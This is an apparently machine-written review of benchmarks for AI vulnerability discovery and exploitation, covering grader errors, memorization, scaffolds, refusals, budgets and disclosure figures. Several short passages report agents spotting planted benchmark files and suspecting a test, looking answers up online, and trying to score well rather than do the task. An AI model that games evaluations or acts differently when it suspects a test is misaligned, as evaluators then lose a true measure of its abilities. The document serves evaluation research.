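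Vercel, a web-hosting company, makes a scanner called deepsec and sells access to the models that run it. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) tested models on a single undisclosed project, with 50 chosen starting files and 231 known flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, finding 71 flaws (30.7%) for $55.98. Claude Opus 5 found 65 for $127.93. In 20 of the 25 published results, the model found less than a fifth of the flaws.

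Vercel and depthfirst disagree about which models raise false alarms. depthfirst found that stronger models find more flaws but are less precise. It describes GPT-5.6 Sol as thorough but says its reports often wouldn't interest a security team. It found Gemini 3.6 Flash more precise because that model stops after one or two ideas. On Vercel's test, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest precision, at 96.3%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had 80.0% or less.

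Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each company counts as a false report. At depthfirst, human researchers reject findings that depend on unlikely conditions or would do little harm. Vercel has a language model sort any finding outside the list into real or false. Vercel also measures precision on one project, while depthfirst measures it on 27 tasks and considers only reports about the file with the known flaw. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many false reports a maintainer would receive from a whole-repository scan.

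Ubl and Dodds give recall more weight than precision in their score because missed flaws stay in the code, while false alarms don't make it less secure. This weighting is reasonable if someone has time to read every report, but it also benefits a company that earns more when customers scan more.

### Planted flaws and historical flaws

The main advantage of planting flaws is that no published fix exists for a model to have memorized. The designer can also choose which kinds of flaw to include and knows where each one is. Historical flaws come with public records and fixes, but real developers made them accidentally during ordinary work, so evaluators don't have to guess what a realistic mistake looks like.

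Planting a flaw doesn't completely prevent a model from relying on memorized code. If the project is well known, the model may have memorized the original code and could find the flaw by detecting the changed line, without understanding the flaw itself. None of the published results on CWE-bench or the AI Cyber Challenge rules this out, though an hour-long repair that has to block several exploits would be hard to do from memory alone.

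A planted flaw may also look artificial. Shi, Lin and colleagues argue that synthetic bugs rarely depend on conditions as complicated as those behind real bugs, or involve as many parts of a program. The AI Cyber Challenge partly supports this. Some of its planted flaws were backdoors labeled with the word "flag", as in a hacking puzzle, and an agent could fix these flaws by deleting the backdoors.

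Agents can sometimes tell that they are looking at planted code. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes an audit of OpenSC, a program for smart cards, to which researchers had added decoy files. The agent, running Qwen3.8-Flash, noticed the files at once and guessed that the creator of a benchmark had put them there. It later considered whether they were the intended targets and went back to them. One file had more than 8,000 lines, so it was far more conspicuous than a planted flaw that changes a single check. Still, an agent that suspects a test can look for code that seems out of place, and this wouldn't help it find a flaw that a developer introduced by accident.

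Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed every CWE-bench task by hand, worded the instructions like real requests, and made sure that the fix for a project's old, published vulnerability wouldn't pass. These checks make the tasks fairer, but they don't show that the planted flaws are as hard to notice as real ones. Showing that would require testing the same agents on both kinds of flaw in similar code.

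Historical flaws are a biased sample too, because someone has already found them, and flaws that nobody has found yet may be harder to find. A fuzzer could trigger every flaw in CyberGym-E2E, so most are memory errors in programs that read files or other structured data. Evaluators can also distort a historical flaw when they turn it into a task. Several code-review benchmarks create a "bad" change by undoing a later fix, so the agent sees little except the relevant lines. Yang and colleagues instead traced each flaw to the change that introduced it and kept that whole change, including the unrelated edits.

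The evaluators' list of flaws is incomplete in either case. The AI Cyber Challenge teams found 25 real flaws in projects where the organizers had planted 63 others, so an agent that reports an unlisted flaw may be right even when the evaluators planted the listed ones.

CWE-bench spreads its tasks fairly evenly over ten groups of weaknesses, with 17 to 40 tasks in each, so its overall score gives rare and common kinds of flaw similar weight. Attackers have no reason to weight them this way. They want a flaw that they can reach from outside and that gives them something valuable, and they may combine several minor flaws. An agent that fails on most kinds of flaw could still be dangerous if it were good at finding one kind in widely used software.

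## How a finding is judged right or wrong

Every benchmark score depends on a grader, which is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether a finding is correct. Graders can fail to recognize a real flaw that isn't on their list of known flaws. They also misjudge findings about listed flaws, and these errors can change which model scores highest.

### Three graders for the same crashes

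In SEC-bench Pro, an agent has to make a browser engine or the Linux kernel fail because of one particular flaw. A crash alone doesn't prove success, since the input may have triggered a different flaw. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of grading the same submissions:

- **Any crash:** the input counts if it crashes the vulnerable version.
- **Before and after:** the program must also run and exit normally once the developers' fix is in place. CyberGym uses a rule of this kind.
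- **Model-based judge:** SEC-bench Pro's own grader, a language model that compares runs on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions to decide whether the target flaw caused the crash.

To find out which grader was right, they inspected by hand every submission that could have been a valid success. They found 464 successes across six models and three targets, counting one for each task that a model solved. The table shows how many V8 tasks each grader credited to three of the models. Precision is the share of credited successes that were valid, and recall is the share of valid successes that the grader credited. For the two rules, both figures are calculated from the published error counts.

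| Grader | GPT-5.5, V8 | GPT-5.4, V8 | Opus 4.6, V8 | Precision, all runs | Recall, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 58 | 42 | 42 | 79.9% | 100% |
| Before and after | 18 | 16 | 17 | 90.0% | 56.0% |
| Model-based judge | 49 | 36 | 23 | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Manual review | 49 | 36 | 23 | | |

GPT-5.5 caused crashes in 58 V8 tasks but hit the target in 49. Opus 4.6 caused crashes in 42 and hit the target in 23. If any crash counted as a success, Opus 4.6 would tie with GPT-5.4, which hit the target in 13 more tasks.

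The before-and-after rule gave 29 wrong credits across all runs instead of 117, but it discarded 204 of the 464 valid successes. On V8, it made the three models look almost equal and put Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 lost 12 valid successes under this rule but gained credit for six invalid ones, while GPT-5.4 lost 21 and gained credit for one.

The ranking changes because the graders' error rate differs from model to model. Lee and colleagues suggest that counting any crash favors weaker models, which follow the instructions less closely and submit more irrelevant inputs. This fits the V8 results but not those on SpiderMonkey, where 22 of GPT-5.5's 68 crashes were off target, compared with 5 of Opus 4.6's 34. Subtracting a fixed percentage from every score therefore can't correct the errors.

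The before-and-after rule rejects a valid input if the fixed program ends with a harmless error instead of a normal exit, if the test run fails for an unrelated reason, or if the developers' fix left a related crash that the input still reaches. A more forgiving rule would accept some of these inputs. Lee and colleagues tried accepting a normal exit on either the fixed or the latest version, but this still gave credit wrongly in 61 cases, because the disappearance of a crash does not show which flaw caused it.

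The judge recognized 451 of the 464 successes and wrongly credited four failed attempts. All its errors were on Linux. Error reports from the browser engines give the exact file and line, which makes it easier to tell whether a crash came from the target. The judge's precision and recall may be slightly overstated, because Lee and colleagues both designed the judge and did the manual review, starting from its verdicts.

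Other model-based judges have been checked less. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), GPT-5.5 grades findings from several models, including its own. The researchers haven't measured whether it favors its own findings or compared it with human graders at scale. GPT-5.5 also returned seven "unknown" verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.6's findings, possibly because it had trouble with that model's writing style. A judge that understands some models' reports better than others' could change the models' ranking, as the crash rules do.

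### Passing CyberGym with the wrong flaw

The before-and-after rule works better on CyberGym, but it still counts some wrong answers as right. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) ran GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks, and it passed 1,286 (85.3%). They then checked whether each passing input had triggered the flaw in the task's original crash report. They counted an input as a hit if its crash matched the report's in error type and last few function calls. Otherwise, they usually had a language model compare the causes of the two crashes.

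Of the 1,286 passes, 89 came from a flaw other than the target, and 10 had too little evidence to tell. Without these 99, GLM-5.3's score falls to 78.8%. One of the 89 was in HarfBuzz, a text layout library. The target flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table, but GLM-5.3's input crashed the code that reads another kind. The input passed because the developers had also fixed that second flaw between the two versions.

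The rule rarely rejected valid inputs in this run. Of the 149 inputs that crashed both versions, only 20 had hit the target, which is 1.7% of all the inputs that hit it. The rule discarded 44% of valid successes on SEC-bench Pro, but that error rate doesn't apply to CyberGym. CyberGym's small test programs probably exit normally more often once a flaw is gone, while a browser engine may still report a harmless error in the script. Ding and Wu's figures are uncertain, since nobody has independently validated the language model's verdicts.

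Some of the tasks are also faulty. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 (22.4%). In 205, the "fixed" version still contains a flaw that fits the description. In another 110, the description and the fix both concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report. Most of these labels came from two passes by a language model, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the passes disagreed. In a blind review of 90 tasks on which they agreed, reviewers changed two labels.

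These faults make the highest CyberGym scores hard to interpret. TrendAI's system left only about 45 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 65 of the 110 tasks whose description points to the wrong flaw. Some of those passes may have come from the flaw in the description. GLM-5.3 passed 70 of the 110, and 28 of its passes came from a flaw other than the target.

### Repairs that only stop the crash

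A grader can also give too much credit for a repair. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ projects. It used only flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of the tasks. Their success rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and to roughly half when the repaired program also had to handle ordinary inputs correctly. On average, testing only the original crashing input inflated an agent's score 1.83-fold.

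One case that led to this design was a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes passed a function's arguments in the wrong form, and the program crashed later when another component tried to read them. The developers corrected the compiler, whereas an agent added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still made this mistake, and similar code could still crash the program.

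CWE-bench also tests whether a repaired program still works, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had panels of AI judges and human reviewers check those tests.

### Answer keys based on fixes

The mruby flaw would also be hard to score on a benchmark that tests whether a model can locate flaws, because the crash happens in one component and the fix belongs in another. Priyanshu and colleagues distinguish the "trigger site", where an unsafe operation occurs, from the "patch site", where developers have to change the code. VLoc Bench scores the patch site because defenders need to know what to repair. An agent that understood a flaw perfectly but named only the file containing the unsafe operation could therefore score zero. The same answer might earn credit on VulnGym, whose answer key includes the unsafe operation.

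A fix can also change files unrelated to the flaw. Shen and colleagues reviewed the reference fix for each of their tasks. Many contained unrelated changes, which they removed, and some didn't remove the underlying cause, so they discarded those fixes. VLoc Bench drops any fix that spans more than 50 files, but for the rest it counts every changed program file as part of the answer. If a fix changed the flawed file and two unrelated program files, an agent that named only the flawed file would get an F1 of 0.50.

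Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that the changed files may not include every file relevant to the flaw. Both problems lower the score a perfect auditor could expect, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.229 doesn't mean it reached 23% of what is achievable. Scoring human experts on the same tasks would help show the real maximum.

Labels for single functions also usually come from fixes. In *VulValidate* (2026), AI agents check these labels by running the code before and after the fix. Every existing detector tested had a lower F1 score against the corrected labels. Retraining on the corrected labels recovered part of the loss for four of the five detectors on each dataset. Part of the detectors' original scores had therefore come from reproducing errors in the labels.

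VulnGym's hand-checked paths avoid some of these problems, but its five-line tolerance can also produce wrong grades. An agent fails if it names the first line of a 20-line function whose unsafe operation is in the middle, but passes if it names an unrelated statement four lines from that operation. Some attempts that reached a right file but no right line might have passed with a wider tolerance. Ji and colleagues report results for only one tolerance, and their paper has no limitations section.

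The reviewers agreed closely, so the recorded paths are probably correct. But the reviewers only judged paths they were shown, so the record may be missing genuine ones. An agent that reports one of these missing paths gets a lower precision score.

### Real flaws counted as false alarms

The same problem affects any benchmark that counts reports outside its answer key as errors. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a tool that covers 92% to 94% of the files listed as vulnerable. About a quarter of its reports match no listed file. The researchers attribute these reports partly to gaps in the list and partly to the tool reporting too much, but don't know how many come from each cause. The share of correct reports could be close to 100% if all the unmatched reports are right, but is at most about 75% if they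 are all wrong.

Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reports VLoc Bench counts as false alarms in its test on repaired repositories may be valid. They plan to check such reports by hand or with proofs of concept.

GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate of 72.1% is therefore an upper limit, though the true rate is probably still high. For half of those alarms to be right, the model would have had to find a second flaw of the same type in about 36% of the repositories, which is as often as it named at least one correct file for the known flaw. A second flaw is most plausible for broad weakness classes, and the two most common classes in VLoc Bench, resource exhaustion and improper input validation, are very broad.

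### Checking security rules instead of known flaws

A grader can recognize an unlisted flaw by checking whether an exploit breaks a security rule. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 495 such checks, called probes, for 13 open-source Android apps. The agent submits an exploit, and the evaluator runs it against a fresh copy of the app. The probes then check the app and its server for broken rules.

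One of the apps, Home Assistant, controls devices in a home and can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives. No other app should be able to change the phone's recorded location, so a probe compares the location on the server before and after the attack. An agent found that other apps on the phone could supply a false location, a flaw nobody had reported before. The probe could detect the attack without any information about the flaw because it only compares the two locations.

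Five agents attacked the apps both through a malicious app on the victim's phone and remotely from an ordinary user's account. Each agent had two attempts of two hours. With only a compiled app that was deliberately made hard to read, the agents broke at least one rule in 36 of 125 combinations of agent, app and type of attack (28.8%). When they also had the source code, they did so in 41 (32.8%).

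A rise of five combinations is small relative to the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the 28.8% is wide, from 14.4% to 46.2%, because there are only 13 apps and results varied a lot between them. The number of distinct flaws rose proportionally more, from 12 to 17. Access to the source code may not explain all of this increase, since agents that had it also had unrestricted internet access.

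GPT-5.6 Sol found the most flaws, 14 of the 19 that the agents found between them. The comparison is unfair to Claude Opus 5, which found 10, because Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of its work in 42.4% of the runs with a transcript.

In the attacks through a malicious app, the evaluator also used general probes for problems such as crashes and leaked secrets. These probes detected nothing in the 80 successful runs of this type. Every success broke a rule specific to the app, so a grader that looked only for crashes would have credited none of them.

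Zhang and colleagues found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities while building and running the benchmark. Maintainers have validated 12 of them, and six have CVE identifiers. In the scored runs, the agents found 18 of the 23, plus one flaw that was already public. To count distinct flaws, the researchers identified which flaw an exploit had used by running it on versions of the app with and without a particular fix. They did not need a fix to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

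The probes can still miss attacks. When the researchers tested them with exploits for 24 known flaws, the probes detected 19. Four of the five misses happened because no probe covered the effect or there was no earlier state to compare it with. The 79% detection rate may not apply to unknown flaws, since the researchers had found almost all 24 themselves. They had also chosen the rules partly by watching agents in trial runs, which may favor the kinds of flaw that agents already find. In 317 of the 500 scored runs, the agent submitted a working exploit file but no probe detected a violation, and some of those exploits may have broken a rule that nobody had written down.

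To test for false alarms, Zhang and colleagues replaced the exploit with a program that did nothing, and no probe raised an alarm in 25 runs. This rules out probes that go off by themselves, but not ones that harmless activity could set off.

Writing and reviewing the probes took about 30 hours per app, and someone has to update them as the app changes. A maintainer who receives many reports could recover that time, because the same probe can check every later exploit that breaks its rule.

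## Memorized answers, tools and budgets

The same model can get very different scores on the same kind of flaw, even when the grading is correct. The answers may have been in its training data, its scaffold may suit it badly, its safeguards may block the attempt, or it may run out of time.

### Recognizing the software

A benchmark built from published flaws can be contaminated, meaning that the answers were in a model's training data. Finding a memorized flaw is poor evidence that the model could find an unpublished one.

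Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, built the AnonVul benchmark to separate discovering a flaw from recognizing a known one. It has 132 flaws that became public between January 2025 and March 2026, in software written in nine languages. All are flaws in application logic, where the software breaks one of its own rules about who may do what. For example, Graylog, a program for managing logs, was supposed to let ordinary users create access tokens only for their own accounts. It checked whether a user could create tokens but not whose account the token was for, so an ordinary user could obtain an administrator's powers with a request that looked normal.

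The researchers changed product names (Graylog became "operations-console"), version numbers, web addresses and other identifying details to hide which program an agent was examining. They kept roles, permissions and workflows the same, then replayed a known attack to confirm that the flaw could still be exploited and that the developers' fix still blocked the attack.

Six agents made two attempts at each flaw, one with only the running application and one with a read-only copy of the source code as well. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23.11% of its attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 scored between 17% and 19%, and Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.5 scored below 6%. Access to the source code helped every agent. It helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its success rate from 11.36% to 25.00%.

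The researchers then restored the software's identity for 20 of the flaws and ran the six agents again. Successes rose from 51 of 240 attempts (21.25%) to 98 (40.83%). For a flaw in the file server Copyparty, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12.

Memorized answers probably explain only part of this increase. Agents mentioned known or suspected vulnerabilities of the named product in 24.2% of the attempts with identities restored. But a model that recognizes a product may also know how its interface works and what each user role is for. A human auditor would also have that knowledge and would nearly always know the software's name.

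One result suggests that this general knowledge matters. In the anonymized test, 34.6% of failures happened because the agent didn't work out which rule the application was supposed to enforce. The share was 4.9% when identities were restored. But the two figures cover different sets of flaws, and an agent could have learned the rule from an old advisory instead of the product's manual. To separate these explanations, evaluators would need flaws that became public after a model's training, in software that the model knows by name.

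For an unpublished flaw in a well-known program, the anonymized score may therefore be too low and the score with names too high.

With names, 64 attempts went from failure to success, but 17 went from success to failure. On Gitea, a code-hosting platform, Kimi K2.6 recalled several old vulnerabilities and used its attempt to look for those instead of the actual flaw. Some of the 17 reversals may be chance, though, because Yang, Xu and colleagues also saw five successes turn into failures when they repeated attempts without changing anything.

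### When the flaws became public

Evaluators can also reduce contamination by choosing recent flaws. VulnGym does this with advisories from November 2025 to April 2026. However, two of the models that Ji and colleagues tested, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026, so their developers could have included some of these advisories in the training data. This protection also expires, since later models can train on the same advisories.

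VLoc Bench has much less protection against memorized answers. The 500 security flaws in it became public between 2016 and 2026, only 21 of them in 2026. The agents also see each repository with its original files and folders, which makes a well-known project easy to recognize.

Memorized answers raise scores, so they cast more doubt on a high score than on a low one. If GPT-5.5 remembered some of the fixes in VLoc Bench, its F1 of 0.229 would have been lower without them. Priyanshu and colleagues included the year of disclosure in their analysis of what makes a task hard, and it wasn't among the ten strongest predictors. This suggests that memory made little difference, but only weakly, because nearly all the flaws were old enough for the models to have seen them.

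An agent with internet access can look up an answer it hasn't memorized, as happened in early Linux runs of SEC-bench Pro. In those runs GPT-5.5 solved 122 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 105, a difference of 17. In the later offline runs they solved 106 and 72, a difference of 34. Lookups may therefore have made the weaker model seem closer to the stronger one, although Lee and colleagues also tightened the grading between the two sets of runs. More generally, agents have sometimes tried to score well instead of doing the task.

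### The same model in different scaffolds

On VulnGym's 31 hard advisories, the order of the models depended on the scaffold:

| Scaffold | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 (9.68%) | 4 (12.90%) | 4 (12.90%) |
| OpenHands | 7 (22.58%) | 2 (6.45%) | 5 (16.13%) |
| MiniSWE | 5 (16.13%) | 5 (16.13%) | 5 (16.13%) |

DeepSeek V4 Flash came first in OpenHands and last in Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 did twice as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands. In MiniSWE, a simpler scaffold, all three models tied. Used alone, each scaffold would have led to a different conclusion about which model was best.

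These differences amount to a few advisories, and some of them could be luck. But GLM-5.2 did poorly in OpenHands partly because the agent returned no usable answer 18 times, which is a separate problem from weak security skills. There were 39 such failures across all nine combinations. GLM-5.2 in OpenHands was also the most expensive combination to run, while DeepSeek V4 Flash in the same scaffold was among the cheapest.

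Other benchmarks can't show this effect, because they run each model in only one scaffold. In AnonVul and SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and the open-weight models in a third scaffold. Many customers use the models this way, so the results are relevant to them, but some of the difference between open-weight and closed models could come from the scaffold.

VLoc Bench gives every model the same simple interface, but that interface may suit some models better than others. The Antares models, for example, were trained with a similar one. To estimate the most a model can do, an evaluator has to try several scaffolds and report the best result.

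### Refusals

Developers train models to decline some security work and add filters that block requests. These safeguards kept the newer Claude models out of SEC-bench Pro. Lee and colleagues used Amazon's Bedrock service, which was outside the verification program that authorizes those models for offensive security tasks. The results for Opus 4.6 don't indicate how well the newer models would do.

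In a follow-up test on ten AnonVul flaws, GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 attempts, and Yang, Xu and colleagues left it unranked. Counting the refusals as failures would have given it 0%, the same score as MiniMax M2.5, which tried 20 times and failed every time. That score would have reflected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards rather than its ability, since it did very well on SEC-bench Pro in OpenAI's own tests and took over AISI's hardened network when its safeguards were off.

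A refusal shows how a model and its safeguards responded to one request from one account. The same model might do the work for an approved defender, an attacker who gets around the safeguards, or its developer, who can turn them off. Refusals are still useful evidence of what an ordinary customer can get the service to do, so evaluators should report them separately from failures.

Leaving refusals out of the score doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 42 of the other 70. It scores 42% if refusals count as failures and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out. If it had attempted every task, it could have scored anywhere from 42% to 72%, since it might have solved none or all of the 30. The 60% figure is right only if those 30 tasks were about as hard for the model as the rest, but a model may be more likely to refuse the difficult ones that most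 resemble an attack.

An agent that refuses to answer passes VLoc Bench's test on repaired repositories, so GPT-5's high pass rate on that test may partly reflect its caution about security work.

### Fifteen commands, 90 minutes or 100 million tokens

VLoc Bench allows 15 commands per task, SEC-bench Pro allows 90 minutes, and AISI allowed 100 million tokens for its simulated networks. Work that fits within one of these limits can far exceed another. On the V8 browser engine, Opus 4.6 used its tools 655 times per task on average, more than 40 times VLoc Bench's limit, but it used 36.1 million tokens per task, about a third of what AISI allowed.

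Limits on commands, time and tokens each favor a different way of working. Under a command limit, an agent that reads files in small pieces soon runs out of commands, even if it works quickly and uses few tokens. Under a time limit, a slow model or a busy server lowers the score. A token limit removes the effect of speed but penalizes a model that reasons at length before it acts.

Many attempts on VLoc Bench ended because of the command limit. Of the 27 models' imperfect attempts, 32.3% ended without an answer after the agent had used at least 13 of its 15 commands. Qwen3.5-122B ended 66.2% of its attempts this way. Its F1 of 0.091 may show mainly that it didn't adjust its search to such a small budget.

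Evaluators have practical reasons to set low limits. With six agents, 132 flaws and two settings, the main AnonVul test could take up to 528 hours of agent time and $7,920. Allowing $50 per attempt instead of $5 would raise the maximum cost to $79,200.

### Counting only the attempts that finish

Opus 4.6 ran out of time on most of SEC-bench Pro's tasks, so Lee and colleagues also calculated its success rate on the tasks it finished:

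| Model and target | Tasks | Finished in time | Solved, all tasks | Solved, finished tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, V8 | 103 | 36 | 22.3% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.5, V8 | 103 | 102 | 47.6% | 48.0% |
| Opus 4.6, SpiderMonkey | 104 | 43 | 27.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.5, SpiderMonkey | 104 | 103 | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Opus 4.6, Linux | 137 | 57 | 39.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Linux | 137 | 125 | 77.4% | 83.2% |

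GPT-5.5 leads on every target when all tasks count, and Opus 4.6 leads on every target when only finished tasks count. This doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 is better but slow.

The finished tasks are a biased sample because an agent usually stops early when it thinks it has succeeded, and it is more likely to succeed early on an easy task. When it makes no progress, it continues until time runs out, and the task is left out of the calculation. Opus 4.6's successful attempts took less than 40 minutes on average, while its failed ones took more than 80, so leaving out unfinished attempts mostly removes failures. An agent that never stopped until it had a correct input would score 100% on the tasks it finished, even if it had solved only one.

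GPT-5.5's results support this explanation. It solved 47.6% of all V8 tasks but 21 of the 23 (91%) that Opus 4.6 solved, so those 23 were probably easier than average.

The 22.3% is a fair measure of what Opus 4.6 can do on V8 in 90 minutes, which is how Lee and colleagues treat it. Its score would probably be higher with more time, though not necessarily 61.1%. On CyberGym-E2E, the same model caused crashes much more often when it had no cost limit.

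### What more tokens buy

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, AISI reports that models' success on its narrow cyber tasks rose steadily with the number of tokens they could use. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher still with 100 million or more. AISI concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

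AISI's graphs show cumulative success, which can't fall as the budget grows because a solved task stays solved. It can level off, but on the simulated networks Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that it would have improved further with a larger budget.

On AnonVul, a larger budget made much less difference. Yang, Xu and colleagues retested ten flaws that none of the six original agents had solved, raising the limits per attempt from 20 minutes and $5 to 60 minutes and $50. They also added GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which weren't in the original test. Only 8 of 160 planned attempts succeeded, and five of those finished within the original limits, so at most three can be due to the larger budget. GPT-5.6 Sol produced four of the eight successes.

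These results don't contradict AISI's, because the researchers picked ten flaws on which every agent had already failed. But they suggest that extra time is of little use to an agent pursuing the wrong idea. On Grav, a program for managing websites, GPT-5.6 Sol spent an hour and $27.62 testing theories about passwords and logins without finding the flaw. In a hacking challenge, an agent can often tell it is getting closer, for example when it gains access to another machine. An agent looking for a broken rule in an application may get no such signal until it has guessed the rule.

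The benefit of a larger budget for auditing a large codebase probably lies between these cases. More commands would let an agent open more files, which should help in the big repositories where VLoc Bench scores were lowest, but they wouldn't help it recognize a flaw in a file it had misunderstood.

### Different models, different flaws

Two agents with similar scores may have solved different tasks. On SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 solved 46 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 29, but only 20 were the same. Together they solved

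46 + 29 − 20 = 55,

nine more than GPT-5.5 alone. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have shared about 13 tasks (46 × 29 ÷ 104), so they agreed more often than chance would predict but far less than they could have.

Lee and colleagues describe the same divergence on V8, but their results show little of it. Opus 4.6 solved only two V8 tasks that GPT-5.5 missed, and on Linux GPT-5.5 solved nearly everything Opus 4.6 did. The nine extra SpiderMonkey tasks may come from a difference in method, since GPT-5.5 tends to submit one input when fairly confident, while Opus 4.6 tries many variations.

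The security company Echo found much less agreement in a comparison it published in November 2026. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects with the same scaffold and process for checking findings. The models produced 446 findings, and 121 potential issues remained after Echo removed repeated reports, false alarms, documented behavior and problems that an attacker couldn't reach. Of these 121 issues, one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and 100 were found by only one.

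The models' severity ratings also differed. In a JavaScript package with more than 350 million downloads a month, GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos 5.1 rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behavior, not a flaw. After testing, Echo rated it low. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and proof-of-concept testing confirmed that severity for 31 of them.

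Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie argues that a defender using one model might never see the flaw that an attacker finds with another. The low overlap between the models' findings makes this a reasonable concern, but it doesn't show that different models are good at finding different kinds of flaws, because two runs of a single model can also produce very different findings.

Snyk (2026), a company that sells code scanning, had Claude run identical scans five times. Claude's findings were stable when they matched those of Snyk's own scanner. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five. The internet company Cloudflare likewise reports that a single run of its AI scanner finds only about half the bugs that several runs find together, and that the bugs a single run finds tend to be the simpler ones.

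Chance alone could produce a pattern like Echo's. Suppose the three projects contained 314 potential issues and each model had an independent 15% chance of finding any one of them. The expected numbers would be

- found by one model: 314 × 3 × 0.15 × 0.85² ≈ 102
- found by two models: 314 × 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 18
- found by all three: 314 × 0.15³ ≈ 1

These are almost exactly Echo's results of 100, 20 and 1, and three runs of one unreliable model would produce them too. But the calculation assumes that every issue is equally hard to find. Some are easier than others, which should make any three searches overlap more than the calculation predicts. Echo's models may therefore differ in what they look for, but measuring how much would require repeated runs of each model.

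Agreement was higher on AnonVul, where 43 of the 63 solved flaws were solved by at least two of the six agents. AnonVul has more agents and gives each two attempts, so its agents have more chances to overlap. It also counts only flaws from a fixed list, and each success has to break a specific rule. Echo's 121 issues include many that nobody had confirmed with a proof of concept, and any mistakes among them would make the models seem to disagree more.

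Echo's search cost about $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos 5.1 produced the most findings that survived checking, but a defender could run GLM-5.3 thirteen times for the same money. GLM-5.3 was also the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit, so any money saved on the search might go to checking the reports from those thirteen runs.

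## What scans of widely used software have found

Echo searched three real projects for flaws that nobody had listed in advance. AI developers and software companies now run searches like this on hundreds of projects. With no list of known flaws to compare against, a reviewer has to decide whether each report is correct. The reviewer may be a hired security firm, a company's own engineers or the volunteers who maintain the project. Reviewers often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, so a published success rate depends heavily on who judged the reports.

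Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures. Its Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, which use Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more organizations in June. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) tracks what happens to these findings.

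### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

These are the dashboard's figures for November 2, 2026, covering the previous twelve months:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid by the firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed findings |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 31.0% of valid findings |
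| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone checks it. Six security firms hired by Anthropic try to reproduce the findings they receive. If a finding is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers.

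The firms had reviewed about one candidate in six. Their 94.2% confirmation rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look critical or high in severity. The rate also doesn't cover most of the reports that maintainers received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without the firms' review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. If 5.8% of these were false, as among the reviewed findings, that would be about 187 false reports.

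Another 4,147 findings had passed review but hadn't gone to maintainers. Some were probably duplicates of known issues and needed no report. But Anthropic says it and the firms haven't yet reported many confirmed bugs because they lack the capacity.

The backlog of unreported candidates is growing. By May 22, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports to 281 projects. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic calls these flaws "disclosed" although it had told only the maintainers, not the public. In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at that pace. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

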